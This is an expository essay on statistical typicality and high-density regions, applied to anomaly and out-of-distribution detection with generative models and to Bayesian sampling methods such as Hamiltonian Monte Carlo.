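In 1966, the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf avoided this problem by counting only tests that a computer program can carry out. A Martin-Löf test is a list of sets V₁, V₂, V₃, …, generated by a program, in which Vₙ has probability at most 2^(−n). Each successive set corresponds to rejection at a stricter significance level. A sequence fails the test if it lies in all of the sets. For a fair coin, for example, Vₙ could be the set of sequences that start with n heads, so only the sequence of all heads fails.

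A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test. There are only countably many tests, because each is given by a program, and a sample fails each one with probability zero, so it passes all of them with probability one. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Martin-Löf's key observation was that the probability laws mathematicians use are all computable in this sense. Theorems that hold "with probability one" can then become theorems about every Martin-Löf random sequence.

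Landsman proposes to identify typical with random in Martin-Löf's sense, extended from coin tosses to other probability distributions. Randomness here is always relative to a distribution, which must be specified first. *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) rejects the claim that Martin-Löf's definition, or any other like it, captures the intuitive idea of randomness, and suggests judging such definitions by whether they capture a notion of typicality. Landsman also accepts that there is no single concept of randomness.

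Leonid Levin and Péter Gács linked this kind of typicality back to surprise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. As Dekkers and Landsman state the result, the Martin-Löf random sequences of coin tosses are exactly those for which some fixed number c satisfies this inequality at every length n:

K(first n tosses) ≥ surprise of the first n tosses − c

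No program can describe a typical sequence in many fewer bits than its surprise. A thousand heads from a fair coin have a surprise of 1,000 bits, but a program of a few dozen bits could print them. With the biased coin, the surprise falls to 415 bits, which is still far more than the length of the program. The gradient made from static is also atypical by this standard, because its description can leave out the order of the values, which saves about 31,000 bits if all the values are different.

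This standard is stricter than anomaly detection needs. Barrett and colleagues note that the centre of a Gaussian is atypical because it is defined by the distribution, and that the same is true of the point with exactly one third of the probability to its right. The density at that second point is ordinary. By the same reasoning, a measurement of exactly 1 would be atypical, but engineers would not want a detector to flag it.

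### Why no program can certify typicality

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The second program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

Gregory Chaitin proved a related result about random strings, meaning finite strings that no much shorter program can print. Dekkers and Landsman explain that there are infinitely many such strings, but a mathematical theory can prove only finitely many of them to be random.

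Martin-Löf also showed that a single universal test covers all the others. A program running this test will eventually reject a non-random sequence at any chosen level of significance, but it can never confirm that a sequence is random. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014) calls the definition unsatisfactory because no algorithm can check whether a given sequence meets it.

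Martin-Löf randomness is also hard to apply to real inputs. A digital image has finitely many possible values, and Dekkers and Landsman point out that on a finite set, every outcome with positive probability counts as Martin-Löf random. One can use Kolmogorov complexity for finite strings instead, but changing the programming language can change its value by up to a constant. That constant hardly matters for long strings but can determine whether a short string counts as random.

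Only one-sided evidence is computable. If a file compressor shrinks an input to far fewer bits than its surprise under the model, the input is atypical. If it doesn't, the input may still be atypical, because a better compressor might succeed. A working detector can therefore run only a short list of tests, and it will miss any anomaly they don't cover. The test that Nalisnick and colleagues built for neural networks checks only weak typicality, so it accepts anything with a usual log-density. If the model is Gaussian static, for example, it accepts the picture of a bright block next to a dark one.

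## The case that normality needs a stated alternative

A third group of researchers thinks that normal data alone isn't enough to decide between high-density regions and typical sets. They think the designer of a detector first has to say what abnormal inputs look like and which representation of the data to use when measuring density.

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) accept a density threshold for finding outliers, meaning improbable inputs. But they argue that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs requires comparing two distributions, because an OOD input comes from a source other than the training distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is q/p, where p is the density of normal data and q is the density of the alternative, the distribution that anomalies come from. Thresholding this ratio is equivalent to thresholding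 p only if q is constant.

In their example, normal data follows a standard Gaussian, and the anomalies follow a Gaussian with the same centre and a much smaller standard deviation ε. Log-density under the standard Gaussian is on average (1 − ε²)/2 higher for the anomalies than for the normal data. A model that has learned the distribution of the normal data perfectly will therefore tend to give the anomalies higher normality scores than the normal data.

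### When the best region is a shell

Under a different alternative, the best region to accept is a shell. Suppose normal data follows a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and anomalies come from two Gaussians with the same centre as the normal data. A share w of the anomalies comes from the Gaussian with standard deviation a < 1, and the rest from the one with standard deviation b > 1. If the normal data is television static, the anomalies are pictures with too little or too much contrast.

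A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has density (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · e^(−r²/(2σ²)) at distance r from the centre. Write s for r². Dividing the density of the anomalies by that of normal data cancels the factors of 2π and leaves

q/p = A·e^(−αs) + B·e^(βs)

where A = w·a^(−d), B = (1 − w)·b^(−d), α = (1/a² − 1)/2 and β = (1 − 1/b²)/2. All four are positive because a < 1 < b. Differentiating twice with respect to s gives

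α²A·e^(−αs) + β²B·e^(βs)

which is always positive, so the ratio is a convex function of squared distance. It has a single lowest point and rises on both sides of it.

The best test accepts an input if q/p is at most a constant c, chosen to give the required false-alarm rate. When q/p is a convex function of s, the accepted values of s form one interval, s₁ ≤ s ≤ s₂. At the centre, where s = 0, the ratio is A + B. If A + B exceeds c, then s₁ > 0 and the accepted region is a shell with a hole around the mode.

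For example, take 100 dimensions, a = 0.9, b = 1.1 and equal numbers of both kinds of anomaly. Setting the first derivative to zero gives s = ln(αA/(βB))/(α + β), which puts the lowest point at r = 9.99, almost exactly where samples of normal data lie. At the centre, the density of anomalies is about 19,000 times that of normal data. These three rules all have a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Rule | Distances it accepts | Low-variance anomalies caught | High-variance anomalies caught | All anomalies caught |
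|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density threshold | Below 11.2 | Under 0.1% | 40% | 20% |
| Typical set | 8.5 to 11.3 | 23% | 34% | 28% |
| Threshold on q/p | 8.6 to 11.4 | 30% | 28% | 29% |

The typical set does almost as well as the best test here, without requiring knowledge of a, b or w. But if all the anomalies had high variance, the ratio would rise steadily with distance and the density threshold would be the best test. If they all had low variance, the ratio would fall steadily, and the best test would reject only a ball around the mode. A designer can't tell from the normal data which of these cases applies.

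### Density depends on the description of the data

A uniform alternative is not a neutral choice, though defenders of high-density regions might argue that it is. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows why. It proposes that, given a perfect density model, whether an input counts as anomalous should not depend on any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, because the new coordinates contain the same information. Density does not meet this requirement, because under a change of coordinates f, the density of f(x) is p(x) divided by the factor by which f stretches space near x.

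Suppose darts land evenly over a round board of radius 1. A dart's distance x from the centre has density 2x, which is highest at the rim. If we record the squared distance instead, small intervals near x are stretched by a factor of 2x, so we divide the density by 2x and get 1 everywhere. If we record the fourth power, the factor is 4x³ and the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is highest at the centre. The same throw can therefore have a high, average or low density, depending on which quantity we record.

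The typical set has the same problem because its definition relies on density. When throws are measured by squared distance, every throw has a surprise of zero and the average surprise is also zero, so the typical set contains every throw. Le Lan and Dinh prove that under mild conditions a change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform, or give each point almost any density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without altering the distribution as a whole.

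Changing coordinates can also turn one definition into the other. If we describe static by its length r and direction instead of its pixel values, the density gains a factor of r^(d−1) and peaks near the Gaussian shell, so a high-density region in these coordinates leaves out the blank grey square.

Many of these transformations are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers rarely choose features to mislead a detector. But camera settings, image processing and downsampling also change the coordinates, usually for reasons unrelated to anomalies. The argument is weaker for discrete data because relabelling outcomes doesn't change their probabilities, though other choices, such as how to split text into tokens, can.

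The ratio q/p avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. The designer still has to specify q, and "uniform" is not specific enough, because if anomalous darts land uniformly over the board, their distances from its centre are not uniformly distributed.

### Dividing out the background

In 2019, two groups using deep generative models built detectors that can be read as ratio tests. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to identify bacteria from fragments of DNA. A classifier used for this will receive fragments from many species missing from its training data. They found that a fragment's likelihood depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which is a poor guide to whether the species is new. For pictures of clothing, the likelihood depended heavily on the number of black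 background pixels.

They treated each input as a background part and a meaningful part, generated independently. To remove the background's influence, they trained a second model on corrupted copies of the training data. The corruption replaces randomly chosen letters or pixels with other values, at a rate of 10% to 20% in most of their experiments, which destroys the meaningful patterns but keeps the general statistics. The score is

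LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the model of normal data and p₀ the background model. If both models represent the background equally well, its contribution cancels. A low score indicates an anomaly.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replaced the second model with an ordinary lossless image compressor. Simple images tend to get high likelihoods, whatever they show. Their score therefore subtracts the compressed length of the image, L(x), from its surprise:

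S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A code that uses L bits for an image corresponds to a distribution that gives the image probability 2^(−L), so S is a log-likelihood ratio with the compressor as the alternative. Because a high score indicates an anomaly, testing for a high score is also the one-sided typicality test that a compressor makes possible.

Both corrections greatly improved detection on the dataset pairs where likelihood had failed worst. The table gives the AUROC for each. Glow is a normalising flow, and PixelCNN++ is an autoregressive model.

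| Method and model | Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, PixelCNN++ | Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Ren and colleagues, PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Ren and colleagues, recurrent network | Known bacteria | Later-discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| Serrà and colleagues, Glow | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
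| Serrà and colleagues, Glow | CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Serrà and colleagues, PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Serrà and colleagues, PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 photographs | TinyImageNet photographs | 0.642 | 0.589 |

CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but of different objects. Using a compressor to correct for image complexity separates house numbers from photographs of animals and vehicles, but provides little information about which object a photograph shows. The corrections work best when the alternative they imply resembles the real anomalies.

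Zhang and Wischik regard these methods as the principled approach, not as fixes for likelihood, with different stand-ins for the unknown q. Bishop used a constant, Ren and colleagues used corrupted training data, and others have used a model trained on a huge, varied collection of web images. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the last approach by estimating the ratio directly, without modelling either density, and uses auxiliary outlier data to stand in for q.

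Choosing a good stand-in for the alternative is not enough. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell clothing images from corrupted ones. A perfect classifier would give the same ratio as their two generative models, but theirs scored 0.455 on handwritten digits, worse than guessing. They suspect that features good for spotting corruption don't help detect other anomalies. The ratio method also needs someone to decide what the background is, and the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says it doesn't fully solve the problem for this reason.

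### Dogs, cats and the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, July 2025) extended the criticism to most of the field. Many detectors rely on a classifier and flag an input if the classifier is unsure of its label or if its internal features are far from those of the training data. Neither condition is the same as coming from another distribution. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and a common feature-based detector had an AUROC of only 0.537 at detecting the dogs.

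They make a similar criticism of generative models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is out of distribution depends on q(x)/p(x), and p(x) alone gives no information about this ratio. In one example, normal data follows a Gaussian with mean 0, anomalies follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The detector applies a density threshold to a Gaussian model with mean μ. The correct model, with μ = 0, has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ towards minus infinity raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible, even though the model then fits the normal data very poorly. This happens because a model centred far to the left ranks inputs from smallest to largest, as the true ratio does.

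Li and colleagues saw the same conflict with real data. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to features that a neural network extracted from photographs. Detection of unfamiliar photographs steadily improved as they made the fit worse by replacing the estimated covariances with a cruder shape.

In their best-known example, a training set contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and a model learns the frequency of each breed. Any dog then looks about 100 times more abnormal than any cat, because the dogs' probability is split among 100 times as many breeds. This ranking is useless for detecting other animals and objects, and a model that only distinguishes dogs from cats would work better. The right level of detail for describing the data depends on what the user wants to count as abnormal.

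A typical set doesn't solve this. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread evenly over 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. Each dog breed then has a surprise of 7.6 nats and each cat breed 3.0. The entropy is 5.3 nats, which is 2.3 nats from both, so the typical set includes either every animal in the training set or none of them, depending on whether its margin is wider than 2.3 nats.

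Li and colleagues also argue that typicality depends on which feature one measures. The mode of a high-dimensional standard Gaussian has an atypical length but a typical average, because its values are all 0 and the values in a sample average close to 0. An image whose values are all 1 has exactly the typical length but a very atypical average. The formal definition of the typical set singles out length only because it uses density, so it still depends on the choice of coordinates.

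### Testing without a known alternative

Supporters of typical sets reply that people running a factory or a hospital often can't predict what the next anomaly will look like. Nalisnick and colleagues designed their test to require no knowledge of the alternative distribution q, because a ratio test needs an explicit q, which may be hard to define. They acknowledge that their test can therefore miss anomalies, however large the batch, if the alternative's typical set lies inside that of the normal data.

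An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how a badly chosen alternative can fail. They trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for anything else, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. The classifier put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the third class, but could not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice.

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, tried to reduce the dependence on the alternative by combining the typicality test with Rao's score test, which measures how strongly an input would pull the model's parameters away from their trained values. In their Gaussian example, where only the mean can change, the score for a single input is r². The score test is then equivalent to a density threshold, so combining it with typicality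 joins the two competing definitions.

Each test detects some anomalies that the other misses. The typicality test flags an input at the mode, but the score test does not. The typicality test misses Gaussian samples restricted to positive values because their lengths are ordinary, but the score test can detect a pair of them because their sum is too long. Bergamin and colleagues convert each result to a p-value, the probability that normal data would give a result at least as extreme. They then combine the two p-values as −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂) and flag an input if the total is large.

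With clothing as normal data and handwritten digits as anomalies, the combined test had an AUROC of 0.937 or 0.954, depending on how the PixelCNN++ model was trained. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the test scored 0.683 or 0.730 using the same type of model. Both ratio methods scored about 0.93 on that pair, so a suitable guess about the alternative improved detection considerably. Bergamin and colleagues object that choosing a suitable corruption or compressor requires some knowledge of the anomalies.

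The combined test also favours some alternatives over others, as its authors accept. Any rule for accepting inputs is the best test against some alternative, namely one in which anomalies resemble normal data except that they fall outside the accepted region more often. An agnostic test can control its false-alarm rate, since setting that rate requires only normal data, but its power to detect anomalies still depends on what they turn out to be.

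## How much the two sets differ

The usual example of an input on which the two definitions disagree is the blank grey square, which a source of static will never produce. The choice between the definitions matters only if they also disagree about inputs that do occur. A theorem in information theory limits how much two sets can differ when both contain nearly all the samples.

### The smallest set of high probability

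The typical set is larger than the high-density region, which is the smallest set that holds most of the probability. Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas show in *Elements of Information Theory* (1991) that the two sizes are still close in one sense. For long sequences of n independent symbols, each with entropy H, the typical set has about 2^(nH) members, and every set that holds most of the probability has at least about that many.

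The proof starts from the fact that two sets of high probability must overlap. Let A be the typical set with margin ε, and suppose it misses a probability of δ₁. Let B be any other set, and suppose it misses δ₂. A sample that falls outside the overlap has missed A or B or both, which happens with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂. So

P(A and B) ≥ 1 − δ₁ − δ₂

Everything in the overlap is typical, so each sequence there has a probability of at most 2^(−n(H−ε)). To add up to 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, the overlap needs at least this many sequences, and B has at least as many as the overlap:

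size of B ≥ (1 − δ₁ − δ₂) · 2^(n(H−ε))

For long sequences, δ₁ is close to zero and ε can be as small as we like. The constant factor in front of the power of two becomes negligible as the power grows. Once the typical set holds enough probability, the smallest set can't be larger than it, so the smallest set also has at most 2^(n(H+ε)) members.

Cover and Thomas state the theorem for sets that hold more than half of the probability. *The Source Coding Theorem* (2003), a chapter of David MacKay's textbook on information theory, extends it to sets that hold any fixed share, even 1%. MacKay argues by showing that a set with too few members must hold almost none of the probability. For example, 1,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads three times in four have about 2^811 typical sequences. Any set of 2^690 sequences holds at most about 5 millionths of the probability, even if it consists of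 the most probable ones, starting with all heads.

The theorem compares only the exponents of the two sets' sizes. In the notation of Cover and Thomas, two sizes aₙ and bₙ are equal "to first order in the exponent" if (1/n) · log(aₙ/bₙ) goes to zero. One set can be a thousand times the size of the other at every length, or even 2^√n times, and still meet this condition. Nalisnick and colleagues write that the typical set is of the same order as the smallest set, which is true in this sense.

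### The coin again

The high-density region described earlier for 16 tosses of the biased coin consists of the 14,893 sequences with at least ten heads. Dropping the sequences with 15 or 16 heads leaves those with 10 to 14, which is exactly the typical set for a margin of 0.2 bits per toss. This removes only 17 sequences, about one in 900, but they carry 6.3% of the probability. About one sample in 16 is therefore normal under the high-density definition but abnormal under the typical-set definition.

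With 160 tosses and the same margin, the typical set runs from 100 to 140 heads. The matching high-density region contains every sequence with at least 100 heads and holds 99.98% of the probability. The two definitions disagree only on sequences with 141 heads or more, which have a total probability of about 3 in 100,000 and make up about one in 6 × 10^20 of the region's members. With 1,600 tosses, the probability of drawing a sequence on which they disagree is about 3 in 10^36. At a fixed margin per toss, this probability soon becomes negligible as the number of tosses grows.

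Most users fix the false-alarm rate rather than the margin, though, and then the disagreement doesn't vanish. For 100 tosses, the high-density region with at least 68 heads holds 95.5% of the probability, and the typical set with 67 to 83 heads holds 95.1%. The typical set excludes the sequences with more than 83 heads, which together hold 2.1% of the probability. It includes the sequences with 67 heads instead, and these are so numerous that the typical set has more than twice as many members as the high-density region.

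### The Gaussian in 100 dimensions

The same trade occurs in a 100-dimensional Gaussian, where the innermost 2.5% of samples take up only a few trillionths of the volume of the high-density ball that holds 95%. Cutting out that core removes almost no volume but lowers the probability covered to 92.5%. Getting back to 95% requires moving the outer boundary outwards, where each extra bit of probability takes up far more volume.

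The typical set that holds 95% of samples excludes a slightly smaller core and covers radii from about 8.5 to 11.3. It has 3.6 times the volume of the high-density ball, even though its outer radius is only about 1% larger. The next table compares the two 95% sets for three different numbers of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Samples on which the two sets disagree | Volume of the typical set, relative to the high-density region | Share of the high-density region that the typical set rejects |
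|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.03 times | 5 in a million |
| 100 | 3.4% | 3.6 times | 2 in a trillion |
| 3,072 | 4.7% | 77,000 times | about 1 in 10^62 |

The overlap bound limits the values in the first of these columns. If both sets have a false-alarm rate of α, they can disagree on at most 2α of the samples, which is 10% here. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, they can disagree on at most one sample in 500. Both definitions raise the same number of false alarms, but some of them are for different samples.

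The volume column is a weak argument for high-density regions, because both sets accept a negligible share of uniformly distributed anomalies. A set 77,000 times as large does accept 77,000 times as many, but that is still almost none. Suppose that in 100 dimensions each coordinate of an anomaly is spread evenly between −5 and 5, as in the one-dimensional example used earlier to defend density thresholds. The high-density ball then accepts at most about one anomaly in 10^34, and so does the typical set, although its volume is 3.6 times as large.

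This weakens the main argument for the high-density region without refuting it. The region is still the smallest, but the difference in size, which is useful in one dimension, is too small to notice by 100 dimensions. The factor of 77,000 is also small by the theorem's way of counting, because over 3,072 dimensions it amounts to a difference of less than 0.4% per dimension.

The factor keeps growing because the total margin needed to hold 95% of samples grows like the square root of the number of dimensions, d, since the spread of the surprise grows at that rate. The extra volume is therefore roughly exponential in √d, which is very large in absolute terms but grows slowly compared with volumes that are exponential in d.

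### How far the mode is from typical

We can also measure the disagreement by how unusual the mode's log-density is. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the log-density at the mode is d/2 above the average, which is √(d/2) standard deviations. This distance is 2.2 standard deviations in 10 dimensions, 7.1 in 100, and 39 in 3,072.

The figure for 10 dimensions is less decisive than it may seem, because a typical set that holds 99% of samples includes the mode, the point people usually give as an example of an atypical one. In *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman drew 10,000 samples and found an average log-density of −14.18, against −9.19 at the mode. A margin of 1 around the average covered 34% of the samples, a margin of 3 covered 85%, and a margin of 5, which reaches the mode, covered 97%.

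The reason is that log-density is lopsided. No sample can be more than 5 above the average, because the mode is the maximum, but samples can fall much further than 5 below it. A margin wide enough to take in the long lower tail also takes in everything above the average. For a 99% typical set, the hole around the mode opens only at about 16 dimensions. (For a 95% set, as described earlier, it opens at eight.)

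Gelman suggests some ways round this. One is to accept that a typical set can contain the mode in moderate dimensions. Another is to use the central 99% of log-densities, which leaves out the top and bottom 0.5% of samples and so always excludes the mode. Gelman prefers to talk less about typical sets and more about the distribution of the log-density. This seems sensible for anomaly detection too, where a user could look at the log-densities of held-out normal data and decide which end of the distribution to treat as suspicious.

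Discrete sequences behave similarly. MacKay prints 15 random strings of 100 symbols, in which each symbol is a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 0 otherwise. Their surprises range from 37.3 to 65.9 bits, and the entropy, which is the average surprise, is 46.9 bits. The most probable string, all zeros, has a surprise of 15.2 bits, 3.3 standard deviations below the average. For the coin that lands heads three times in four, the surprise of an all-heads sequence of n tosses is √(n/3) standard deviations below the average, which is 2.3 for 16 tosses and 18 for 1,000.

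### Which inputs the choice affects

Someone who only looks at samples from the right distribution has little reason to care about the difference between the two sets. An analyst commenting under Gelman's post made roughly this complaint, having computed summaries from 10,000 equally weighted samples without needing to mention a typical set. Another commenter agreed that random draws are typical draws.

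Detectors are meant for inputs that may not be samples, and such inputs, like photos taken with the lens cap on, can land in the disputed core however small it is. The two definitions can also give different results for inputs that are far from blank. The inner edge of the 95% typical set is at 0.85√d in 100 dimensions and at 0.975√d in 3,072. If an ordinary picture of static with 3,072 values loses 3% of its contrast, a change most people could not see, it falls outside the typical set but stays in the high-density region.

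This makes the choice matter for faults much milder than a lens cap. Suppose a faulty source produces Gaussian static whose standard deviation is off by 2%, and both detectors have a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Fault, in 3,072 dimensions | Caught by the density threshold | Caught by the typical set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 2% too high | 47% | 36% |
| Standard deviation 2% too low | Under 0.1% | 34% |

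The typical set catches somewhat fewer inputs with too much contrast than the density threshold does, but far more with too little. If the error is 10% instead of 2%, both methods catch nearly all the high-contrast pictures. The typical set also catches nearly all the low-contrast ones, while the density threshold catches almost none. In the earlier comparison, which used 100 dimensions, the typical set caught only 23% of the low-contrast pictures with a 10% error. Adding dimensions makes the typical set much more sensitive to low contrast but doesn't help the density threshold detect it.

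These figures are for a source whose density we know exactly, and a test based on length is bound to detect contrast errors. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the density threshold is still the better choice for a user who is sure that faults only add noise. But a user who doesn't know whether the contrast will be too high or too low loses little by choosing the typical set, at least in this example.

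A deliberate search can also reach the disputed region. A random draw from a 100-dimensional Gaussian will practically never land even halfway in from the shell to the centre, but a program that adjusts an input to raise its density can easily get there, because the direction of steepest increase from every point on the shell leads straight to the mode.

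## Why Bayesian computation does not stop at the posterior mode

Bayesian statisticians also have to choose between finding the point of highest density and drawing samples, but each of their points is a possible setting of a model's unknown parameters. They multiply a prior distribution over the parameters by the probability of the observed data under each setting, then rescale the product to get the posterior distribution. An optimiser can often quickly find the posterior mode, where the density is highest, but statisticians spend far more computing time on samples because they usually want averages over the whole posterior.

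### Answers as averages

The average, or expectation, of a quantity f over a posterior with density π is

E[f] = ∫ f(q) π(q) dq

Carpenter's case study for Stan gives two examples of quantities that are averages over the posterior. The parameter estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the parameter. The probability of an event is the average of a quantity that equals 1 where the event holds and 0 elsewhere.

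Betancourt (2017), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, calls it fatally naive to focus on the mode, where π is largest, when computing such an integral, because the integral adds up density over volume and there is very little volume near the mode. Covering the whole space with a grid is also impractical, since ten points per axis in 20 dimensions means 10^20 evaluations.

Carpenter's simulations show how early the mode separates from the samples. Each row summarises 10,000 draws from a standard Gaussian:

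| Dimensions | Median distance from the mode | Middle 99% of log-densities | Log-density at the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | −11 to −3.8 | −3.7 |
| 16 | 3.9 | −32 to −17 | −15 |
| 64 | 8.0 | −107 to −78 | −59 |
| 128 | 11.3 | −204 to −163 | −118 |

Betancourt concludes that computation should focus on the typical set. The argument is a good one against focusing on the neighbourhood of the mode, but not against using the high-density region, which also holds nearly all the mass. Carpenter notes that other sets will also do, such as the highest-probability set. The core around the mode holds so little mass that including it in the region of integration makes almost no difference. Both choices rely on f not varying too wildly. If f is enormous far out in the tails, neither set may be enough.

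### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stays on the shell

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples by moving a point randomly through parameter space, with rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its probability mass. The simplest version, random-walk Metropolis, proposes a random step from q to q′ and accepts it with probability min(1, π(q′)/π(q)).

In high dimensions, almost every random step leads outwards. Suppose the point is on the shell of a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, where r² is about 100, and the proposal adds independent standard Gaussian noise to each coordinate. This raises r² to about 200 and lowers the log-density by about 50, so the chance of acceptance is around e^(−50), or 2 in 10^22. Much smaller steps get accepted, but the point then needs many of them to move far.

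The gradient of the log-density gives a direction to move in, but a point that only followed it would end up at the mode. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which physicists developed in the 1980s for calculations about protons and neutrons, instead uses the gradient to change the point's momentum. Betancourt compares the method to putting a satellite into orbit, where the right sideways momentum keeps the satellite from falling into the planet.

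Each round of the method has four steps:

1. Draw a random momentum p, usually from a Gaussian with as many dimensions as q.
2. Treat −log π(q) as potential energy and |p|²/2 as kinetic energy. Move the point by Hamilton's equations, under which the position changes at rate p and the momentum changes at the rate given by the gradient of log π.
3. Compare the total energy H at the start and the end. Exact motion would conserve it, but a computer moves in small jumps and makes errors, so accept the end point with probability min(1, e^(H_start − H_end)).
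4. Keep the position, discard the momentum and start again.

For the standard Gaussian we can solve the equations exactly. The position is q(t) = q₀ cos t + p₀ sin t, and so

r²(t) = |q₀|² cos² t + |p₀|² sin² t + 2(q₀·p₀) sin t cos t

In 100 dimensions, |q₀|² and |p₀|² are both about 100. The product q₀·p₀ is only about 10 in size, because two independent random directions are nearly perpendicular. Since cos² t + sin² t = 1, r² stays near 100 and the point moves along the shell. At t = π/2 it reaches p₀, an independent sample from the same Gaussian.

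The new momentum in each round also allows the point's log-density to change. Radford Neal, who brought the method into statistics, commented under *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* that a Metropolis update changes the log-density by only about 1 on average. Replacing the momentum can change the log-density by an amount comparable to its whole range.

### Starting at the mode

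In 2024 the mathematician Nawaf Bou-Rabee told Carpenter that starting this method at the mode of a high-dimensional Gaussian would be a disaster. Carpenter (2024), in *HMC fails when you initialize at the mode*, tested the claim in 10,000 dimensions with 4,000 draws per run. The measure was the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give equally precise averages:

| Starting point | Step size | Effective sample size |
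|---|---|---|
| Mode | Fixed at 1 | 0 |
| Mode | Fixed at 0.5 | About 20 |
| Random | Fixed at 0.5 | About 2,000 |
| Mode | Adapted during warm-up | About 9,000 |
| Random | Adapted during warm-up | About 9,000 |

(The last two exceed 4,000 because errors in successive draws can partly cancel.)

Carpenter's explanation is that every proposal from the mode has a lower density. That is enough to explain the failure of a random walk. Under Hamilton's equations, though, momentum can offset the loss of density, and exact motion from the mode would reach the shell. Hamiltonian proposals from the mode fail because the simulation takes steps that are too large. With the usual leapfrog method and a step size of ε, the energy error for a standard Gaussian is ε²/8 times the change in r², the squared distance from the mode. Going from the mode to the shell changes r² by 10,000, so a step size of 0.5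 gives an error of about 310 and a negligible chance of acceptance. Between two points on the shell, r² changes by only a couple of hundred and the error is a few units. Stan's default settings avoid the problem by using small steps at first and larger ones later.

### A density with no highest point

A Gaussian mode is at least in the middle of the distribution, but in some models the density is highest, or grows without limit, in places that give very little information about the parameters.

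Suppose ten hospitals try the same treatment. Hospital j has a true effect θ_j, and these effects follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unknown standard deviation τ. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. The joint density of the effects and τ contains the factor

τ^(−10) · e^(−(θ₁² + … + θ₁₀²)/(2τ²))

If every effect is zero, the exponential equals 1 and the factor is τ^(−10), which goes to infinity as τ goes to zero. The data can't prevent this, because noisy measurements always have positive probability when the true effects are zero.

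But when τ is small, the effects must all lie within about τ of zero. The volume available to them shrinks as τ^10 and cancels the growth in density. The table gives the result for a flat prior on τ, measurement noise of variance 1, and ten measured effects whose squares add up to 20:

| τ | Highest density at this τ, relative to τ = 1 | Posterior probability of a smaller τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% |
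| 0.1 | 7 × 10^7 | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 7 × 10^17 | 0.17% |
| 0.001 | 7 × 10^27 | 0.017% |

An optimiser that maximises the density will push τ towards zero, which implies that all hospitals are the same, although this is unlikely under the posterior. A high-density region includes the spike in density near τ = 0 because the spike adds so little volume, while a typical set leaves it out. The density no longer goes to infinity if we change coordinates and write each effect as τ times a standard Gaussian variable.

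Carpenter remarks that, for this reason, most of the models Stan users fit have no mode. The *Problematic Posteriors* chapter of Stan's user guide gives another example, a mixture of two distributions with different widths. An optimiser can centre one of them on a single data point and keep narrowing it, which raises the density without limit.

### A most probable path that no particle takes

Brownian motion, the random wandering of a particle in a fluid, has a most probable path, but it is just as unrepresentative. Suppose we record a particle's position along a line 10,000 times in one unit of time, and each step is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1/10,000. The density of the whole path is proportional to

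e^(−5,000 · (sum of squared steps))

Each path is a point drawn from a 10,000-dimensional Gaussian, with one dimension per step. The density is highest when every step is zero, so the particle never moves on the most probable path, the mode. On sampled paths, the sum of squared steps is close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.014.

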